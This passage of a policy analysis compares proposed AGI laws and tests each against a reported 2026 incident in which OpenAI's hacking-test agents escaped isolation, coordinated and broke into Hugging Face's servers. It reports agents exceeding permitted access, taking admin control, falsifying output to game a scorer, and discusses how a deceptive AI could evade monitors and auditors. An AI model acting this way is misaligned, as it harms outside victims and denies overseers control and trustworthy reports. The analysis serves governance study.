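The duties would have more effect if the state also restricted which agents people could use. A legislature might forbid public agencies to deploy an agent until independent testers had shown that it refused illegal orders. It could apply the same condition to private agents with access to power stations or large payment systems, and exempt low-risk assistants. This would be a form of prior approval. A developer could still use a model that followed illegal orders for its own research, unless the condition covered internal use.

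Obeying the law also doesn't guarantee safety. A law-abiding agent could help build a dangerous superintelligence in a country that doesn't forbid it, or acquire control of a large part of the economy.

### What tests of legal compliance have found

Current agents do not obey the law reliably, according to tests from 2025 and 2026. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave agents harmless requests and checked whether the instructions they sent to software tools complied with EU law. Larger models did not comply more often, so developers cannot assume that more capable agents will be more law-abiding. Because the test checked single actions, it could miss an agent that broke the law through several steps that each looked innocent.

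*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), a test based on US copyright law, found that agents tended to put finishing the task ahead of legal constraints. Law-following AI is meant to solve this problem, although a copyright violation is much less serious than the crimes O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind.

The most detailed results concern AI agents that negotiate for consumers. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested them in 1,764 scenarios, such as disputes over refunds and deposits. The paper takes five duties from the law that governs human agents: loyalty, staying within the client's instructions, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Across all models, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty, and the rate for individual models ranged from 18% to 96%.

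Simple rule-based agents succeeded without breaching the main duties in 92% of cases, so the duties could be met. In one comparison, a single sentence disclosing the client's information wiped out everything the agent had gained by negotiating. Liu tested remedies on only one model, and neither better instructions nor a safeguard in the surrounding code helped much.

These breaches are mostly private wrongs against a client, so the 48% figure is not a crime rate. The results are still evidence against relying on law-following agents now. Developers might get better results by training models specifically to comply with the law, but they would then have to show that a model behaves the same way when nothing suggests it is being tested.

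### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) extends the idea to international agreements. States would agree that certain AI agents must refuse to help breach a particular treaty. If the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence were in force, for example, a government's agent would refuse to plan a secret training run or falsify the register of chips.

An AI agent that follows only domestic law might help its government break a treaty, because a treaty binds states and does not always become part of their domestic law. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that some treaties create international obligations that American courts cannot enforce without further legislation. A treaty-following agent would refuse to help break such a treaty, even in offices that foreign inspectors might never see.

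The agent would also have to interpret the treaty. International law has general rules for interpretation, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. But governments often disagree about what a treaty means even when they apply these rules. If an American agent and a Chinese agent each adopted their own government's reading, the design would add little. If the parties trusted a joint body, they could let it settle disputed points and send its rulings to all the agents.

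Treaty-following AI works best when a government depends on AI agents and cannot easily replace them. A state that planned to cheat could use human staff or train an agent without the restriction. Other parties would therefore need to check which model the state was running, and it might refuse because its agents handled military secrets. The design would make some violations harder to organise, but treaty institutions would still have to detect them.

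### Companies that an AI runs

Brensing proposes a more gradual form of legal personhood that uses existing company law:

1. People set up and control a holding company.
2. The holding company owns an operating company with a limited purpose.
3. An AI system runs the operating company, which can own assets, make contracts and answer lawsuits in its own name.
4. The operating company keeps its activities transparent, and the people in charge of the holding company can reverse the arrangement.

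This does not require deciding whether the AI is conscious. A pilot with limited companies in the EU is under development but has not yet shown that the structure works.

The proposal builds on legal scholar Shawn Bayern's 2016 argument that American law might let an autonomous system run a limited liability company. Lynn LoPucki replied in 2017 that such companies could help people evade responsibility and commit crimes. Brensing thinks that later rules requiring companies to disclose their real owners partly address this concern. They now address less of it in the United States because the Treasury exempted domestic companies from its reporting rule in March 2025.

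This structure gives humans more control than the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, but it gives the AI less reason to cooperate. People own the operating company, which owns the earnings, so they could take the profits and replace the AI, much as an owner can today. The arrangement might help victims and business partners, but it would not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

Limited liability could also leave victims unpaid. A parent company does not normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts, and a German limited company needs only €25,000 of share capital. Brensing wants ultimate liability to rest with the holding company. That would require a guarantee, insurance or a special rule, and the holding company would need enough money to pay.

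### When the AI does not comply

A court could punish an AGI with property rights by fining it, seizing its assets or barring it from certain kinds of trade. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how far the breach helped the AGI to become ungovernable, because an illegal upgrade might harm nobody at first. If d is the chance of detection, P the penalty and G the AGI's gain from the breach, the penalty deters it only when

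d × P > G.

The penalty for a breach cannot exceed the value of the AGI's assets and future trade. If a breach would let the AGI escape human control altogether, its gain could be larger than any such penalty, and the system would fail when people needed it most.

In less extreme cases, banks could freeze the AGI's accounts and data centres could cut off its computing power, but they would need to know which system to act against. Salib and Goldstein leave open how the law should count copies of an AI, and an AGI that expected a fine might move its money to a copy with a clean record.

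The first safeguard for a law-following agent is its training. If that fails, fining an agent that owns nothing is pointless, so a regulator would have to order someone to switch it off, and victims would have to sue the developer or the company that used it. Brensing cites a proposal by Hadfield and Koh to give agents assets that a court could seize, but a thief who had copied an agent's weights would be unlikely to set aside money for its victims.

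Enforcement is hardest when the government is responsible for the breach. A president who wanted AI agents to carry out illegal orders could tell officials to retrain the agents or switch to a different model. Judges or legislators could prevent this only if they had independent experts who could inspect the model in use, and if officials obeyed their orders.

If an AI runs a company, its human controllers can remove it and a court can dissolve the company, but neither step stops a copy of the AI running elsewhere. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whom Brensing cites, distinguish an "escaped AI", which has left its owner's control, from an "orphan AI", whose owner has disappeared. If the law gave such AIs duties, a court could hold them liable, but someone would still have to find the computers they were using and have the authority to turn them off.

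## One incident under each design

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The case is useful for comparing AGI laws because it began inside a company, involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and did real but limited harm to outsiders. This section assumes that each of the eight designs was in force that summer as written.

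### The facts that matter in law

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure the models' full ability, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A research prototype did most of the damage. The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part.

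OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

What the company knew, and when, would be central to almost any legal case. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

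- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- 5 July: staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They blocked the known routes, and testing resumed on 7 July.
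- 11–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on 16 July.
- 19–20 July: another alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion. It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face, then told the public on 21 July.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and a user's account at a firm OpenAI does not name.

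The attack on Hugging Face wound down before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the outside investigators could not establish why. Others went on to attack OpenAI's own research network until the company intervened. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version running.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could redact non-public information. They did not examine the company's investigation or confirm the claims in its report.

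### Before training

The 2025 draft treaty and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have prevented the incident most simply, by forbidding OpenAI from training the model. Companies rarely publish their compute totals, but a model on the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly exceeded both the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations and the bill's 10^25 threshold for a pause. Both would also have blocked every comparable model that behaved well.

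Under Aguirre's design, a model below his cap of 10^27 operations could have gone ahead if a regulator approved its safety plan. OpenAI trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and both traits contributed to the attack. Given that training, a reviewer might well have asked how the company would contain the model during a hacking test, but probably no one would have predicted the message board.

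The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have let the Department of Energy demand information about the model but not refuse permission. The EU's AI Act would have required OpenAI to assess the risks, if the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires large developers to publish how they decide whether to use a model internally, and an independent verification organisation (IVO) could have criticised what OpenAI published. Weil's proposal would have required insurance, and an insurer might also have asked about containment. O'Keefe and colleagues would have had OpenAI train its agents to refuse unlawful hacking.

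### During internal testing

OpenAI had its best chance to prevent the intrusion between late May and 10 July, when it had received warnings and Hugging Face's systems were still intact. Of the designs, the FRONTIER Act is the most likely to have led OpenAI to report a warning. It gives a developer 72 hours to report after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has lost control of a model. If the facts of 27 June were enough, the report would have been due on 30 June. If the 72 hours began on 5 July, it would have been due on 8 July, three days before agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

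OpenAI could argue for 20 July, because it says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the agents' communication before then. But American courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work. A prosecutor would also have to show that the model exceeded 10^26 operations, and OpenAI might argue that a prototype was not "used in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill requires. That argument seems weak because the bill mentions internal use so often.

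Even a prompt report might not have stopped the test. The Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order only for an imminent catastrophic risk, and on 5 July the only known damage was to OpenAI's own systems. An IVO might have achieved more by asking why OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not cover these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

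The EU's duty to report serious incidents was less likely to apply at this stage because a serious incident requires harm. The Commission would have had a firmer basis for questions about GPT-5.6 Sol than about the prototype, since Sol was already a commercial product, but it could not impose penalties until 2 August. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's broad definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes scheming and attempts to escape control, according to CongressDocket, but the bill has no standing system for developers to report such incidents. Scherer's agency could have forbidden network connections during testing. OpenAI already intended to isolate its agents, so the rule would have needed an inspector to check whether the isolation worked.

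Inspectors from Sanders and Casar's proposed department could have ordered OpenAI to disable the model. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria include the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation, which the prototype clearly had. But developers discover this capacity through tests like ExploitGym, so the department would have to allow some dangerous tests and supervise them closely.

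Under Aguirre's limit on running speed, OpenAI would have counted 1,200 isolated agents separately. Once the agents shared their work, they arguably became one system, and OpenAI could have exceeded the limit without knowing it.

The remaining designs offered less at this stage. Treaty inspectors would not have seen the tests, because they would have been counting chips. Courts had no victim's case to hear, though an insurer might have required OpenAI to report the June alert. Under law-following AI, testers could have checked whether the agents refused illegal acts before the agents were given network access. This would not have ruled out ExploitGym, because an agent can lawfully attack a target whose owner has provided it for that purpose.

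### During the intrusion

No authority could have ordered OpenAI to stop the attack while it was happening, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and the ban would therefore not have stopped it, and neither would an injunction under Aguirre's or Weil's rules. The Commission, the Department of Energy and a treaty's inspectors would have had the same problem. A referral could also have come too late, because an IVO has up to 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, and the attack lasted about three days.

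Automatic controls might have worked. Aguirre's chip governor could have cut off the agents' computing power, but only if someone had connected it to a monitor that recognised the attack. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A regulator could make a rule like this compulsory.

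The agents themselves were the other possible check. Some refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". Another recognised that its task did not extend to Hugging Face's real systems and paused, but it continued after a fellow agent sent a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. To follow the law reliably, an agent must know who can give permission as well as what the law forbids.

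The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would probably have had little effect, because these agents existed for a test run and had no prospect of years of trade. Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so a threat to one agent's earnings might not have restrained the others.

### Afterwards

The harm almost certainly fell short of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died or been seriously injured, and the stolen code and costly clean-up are unlikely to amount to $1 billion in property damage. The bill counts intangible property but excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares.

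It is harder to say whether the incident posed a catastrophic *risk*. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, so the incident meets the bill's test for type of conduct. An official could argue that tampering with Hugging Face's software might have harmed its many users. The agents changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a released product. OpenAI would reply that the risk of a loss above $1 billion was neither foreseeable nor material.

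The duty to report does not depend on that argument, because loss of control alone triggers it. OpenAI would have had to report confidentially to the Under Secretary, but not to Hugging Face. An emergency order would have been optional, since OpenAI had already stopped the tests. But if the Secretary had issued one by 23 July, OpenAI could have faced penalties of up to $10 million a day for the version still running on 29 July. That is the maximum penalty given in the summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

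If Hugging Face sued, the June alert and the monitors that OpenAI did not use would be strong evidence of negligence. Strict liability would therefore add less here than in an accident without warnings. Judges might also decline to apply it without a statute, since the harm was not physical. Weil's formula for punitive damages would add $1 billion if incidents like this were 1,000 times as likely as a catastrophe whose cost exceeded OpenAI's assets by $1 trillion.

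The Hawley–Murphy liability bill covers reckless hacking by an agent, so the agents' state of mind would matter. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026), but an agent can be reckless without malice. One agent had written in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", which a court could treat as evidence of knowledge under the rules that O'Keefe and colleagues propose.

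Prosecutors using the Sanders–Casar bill would look at the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. Recklessness would be hard to prove if the on-call staff thought they were seeing odd test behaviour. The European Commission could demand documents and open proceedings, as it was preparing to do in December. The Department of Energy could use the case in its annual plan for Congress. A hotline between Washington and Beijing might carry a warning if the agents had entered Chinese computers.

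None of these designs centres on an independent accident investigator. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let outside researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Under a voluntary system, harsh findings might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. The investigators at OpenAI admitted that this concern affected some of their decisions about editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggested that the law should require companies to submit to investigation of incidents above a set level of severity.

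### The eight criteria applied

The table rates the main version of each design on this incident and on the wider problems its critics have raised. "Good" always favours the design, so "good" for cost of error means mistakes would do relatively little harm.

| Design | Timing | Training and internal use | Expertise | Incentives | Enforceability | Cross-border reach | Ability to adapt | Cost of error |
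|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty (2025 draft) | Good: stops large runs before they start | Fair: covers training but leaves most use of existing models alone | Fair: inspectors can count chips more easily than judge research | Fair: trade limits reward joining, but secret projects may pay | Poor: the US and China can each block inspections | Good: binds every member state | Fair: quick changes lapse after 30 days without council approval | Poor: bans useful models and restricts research |
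| National agency (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Fair: officials can test early but cannot refuse a run | Fair: testers see unreleased models that the company may keep using | Good: the Department of Energy has computers and secure laboratories | Fair: fines for avoiding tests, none for doing badly | Fair: clear threshold, but rich firms may afford the fines | Poor: little hold on a firm that releases nothing in the US | Poor: Congress must approve a new threshold | Good: a mistaken test result blocks nothing |
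| EU AI Act | Fair: duties can begin in development, but no approval is needed | Fair: no court has settled whether unreleased models count | Fair: officials can run tests but need company evidence | Fair: large fines, but firms define their own risk levels | Fair: real powers, but no fine over the incident so far | Fair: covers foreign firms that sell in Europe | Good: the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model | Good: developers need no licence, so errors delay little |
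| Compute caps and strict liability (Aguirre) | Good: officials review a plan before training | Good: liability covers building and running a system | Fair: regulators must classify models that do not exist yet | Good: developers pay without proof of fault | Fair: new chips are easier to control than old ones | Fair: follows American chips but not Chinese ones | Fair: an agency can lower the caps, at great cost to firms | Poor: chip licences could become a political weapon |
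| Ban (Sanders–Casar) | Good: the pause stops training | Good: monitoring covers development | Poor: a new department must recruit scarce specialists | Fair: prison deters, but may discourage testing | Fair: officials can count operations but not define superintelligence precisely | Poor: binds American developers first | Good: the Secretary adjusts the threshold yearly | Poor: no exception for a system proved safe |
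| Private verifiers (FRONTIER) | Fair: continuing checks but no approval before training | Good: expressly includes internal use | Good: specialists see unredacted records | Poor: developers choose and pay their verifiers | Fair: emergency orders bind, but recommendations may not | Poor: little hold on firms without US business | Fair: officials can raise thresholds but not lower them | Fair: orders expire, but a mistake could close a product for 45 days |
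| Liability and insurance (Weil) | Fair: insurance comes first, but courts wait for harm | Good: victims can sue over unreleased models | Fair: developers know their risks better than juries do | Good: safer developers should pay less | Poor: fails if harm is untraceable or unaffordable | Poor: foreign assets are hard to seize | Good: courts can apply a general rule to new systems | Fair: bad estimates could overcharge a safe developer |
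| Legal duties and rights for AI | Good: a trained refusal can work during an attack | Fair: depends on whether the duties cover agents under test | Poor: nobody can yet train reliable obedience | Poor: agents without assets have little to lose | Poor: courts may not find or stop every copy | Fair: training travels with the weights until someone changes it | Fair: agents can read new laws but need new tests | Fair: agents may refuse lawful work, and rights may strengthen a dangerous AGI |

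Adding up the marks would be misleading because people will weigh them differently. Someone who thinks AGI could cause extinction will care more about timing than about a mistaken ban, while someone who fears state control of computing will care more about the mistaken ban.

### If the developer were abroad

If the same agents had belonged to a foreign laboratory with no customers, staff or assets in the United States or Europe, the Commission would have no product to withdraw. The FRONTIER Act covers companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", which might include a laboratory that rents American computers, but a US official could not easily collect a fine from it. Hugging Face could win a lawsuit in an American court, but a court in the laboratory's home country might refuse to enforce the judgment. The ban would have stopped OpenAI's research but not this laboratory's.

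Even identifying the laboratory would be difficult. In the real case, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and called the company. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials, and its own records also contained the name of an OpenAI server. A foreign developer that wanted to avoid blame would not have called.

Controls on chips would help if the laboratory depended on American hardware or rented it through a foreign data centre. Otherwise, the United States would need the laboratory's government to cooperate. Inspections under the 2025 draft treaty would help only if that government had joined and China did not veto them. Trade pressure under Trager and colleagues' scheme might improve the government's supervision later but would not stop a three-day attack. If the laboratory had trained its agents to obey the law, it might have prevented the intrusion without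 foreign help, but nobody abroad could make it train them that way.

### If the system could hide its conduct

The real agents did try to alter their records. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified output, all of it small in scale. Greenblatt (2026) explained that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

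Now suppose a system set out to deceive its developer and was good at it. An auditor who read 30 random transcripts would have an 89% chance of drawing at least one with falsified output if 7% of transcripts contained it, but only a 3% chance if one in 1,000 did. The auditor would also have to recognise the falsification. The real transcripts were so long and numerous that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A deceptive system might learn to exploit those agents.

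Rules that depend on the developer's knowledge would fail first. Deceiving a developer to subvert its controls can be a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act, but the 72 hours do not begin until the developer has reason to believe it has happened. The EU's reporting duty, the recklessness test in the ban and ordinary negligence have similar weaknesses. Strict liability would still apply in principle, but the victim would have to trace the attack. A law-following agent could pass every test and then break the law when unobserved. An AGI that owned property might hide both its actions and its money.

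Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that the ban would cover systems able to subvert shutdown commands. However, inspectors could not identify a system that hid this ability. The pause, the treaty's training limits and Aguirre's caps are more robust because officials measure chips and electricity rather than behaviour, but they stop protecting people once a dangerous model exists below the limit. Reports from victims would also become more important. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents, so if Hugging Face had suspected an AI system, it could have alerted officials on 16 July without waiting for OpenAI.

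### Where one design needs another

Even with a treaty, the United States would still need a national law to let inspectors into a private data centre in Texas, register chips and punish a company that trained above the limit. The Sanders–Casar ban also depends on its new department to recognise a forbidden system and on international agreements to stop developers abroad.

Private verifiers need an agency to license them and act on their findings. Aguirre's caps need an agency to compare chip records with registered training runs. Insurers would need much of the information that verifiers collect. A victim needs the developer's logs to prove who caused the harm. The EU's code of practice depends on the Commission's power to question what companies decide under it. Law-following agents need independent testers and a rule that keeps untested agents out of sensitive jobs.

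Some combinations would require amendments. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and later created an AI department with its own shutdown power, it would have to change the clause that makes the Act's emergency procedure exclusive. The Act also keeps incident reports confidential, which encourages companies to be frank with officials but leaves a victim such as Hugging Face without evidence for a lawsuit. Congress could require developers to notify identified victims separately.

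### Prospects in the next Congress

Whatever their merits, binding limits on AI developers would be hard to enact. The Democrats who take control of both houses in January have reason to act, since 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring. But President Trump opposes such limits and can still veto a bill. A treaty would be harder still, because Trump would have to negotiate it and two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent.

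Reporting and liability rules have better prospects than a ban. Bills on both have sponsors from each party, and the administration favours liability. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require developers to report any loss of control over autonomous agents. This rule would have applied to the Hugging Face case without stopping OpenAI's research. Legal rights for AI systems have no comparable support in Congress.

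Committee rivalry could delay even a popular bill. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI as of October, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee on AI, lost the leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who had not stated a position.

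The dispute could affect what the law contains. The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers, while Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Members who oversee different departments may each want the department they oversee to get the power. If both bills passed without changes, a developer could challenge one secretary's order by arguing that only the other had authority.

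A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to assess the causes of incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. Unlike the standing committees, it cannot subpoena a company's records, so it would depend on cooperation, much as METR did. Democrats have indicated that they will use committee oversight to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

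States may act while Congress is still arguing over jurisdiction. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments. New state laws could require incident reports or audits, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would block many of those laws.
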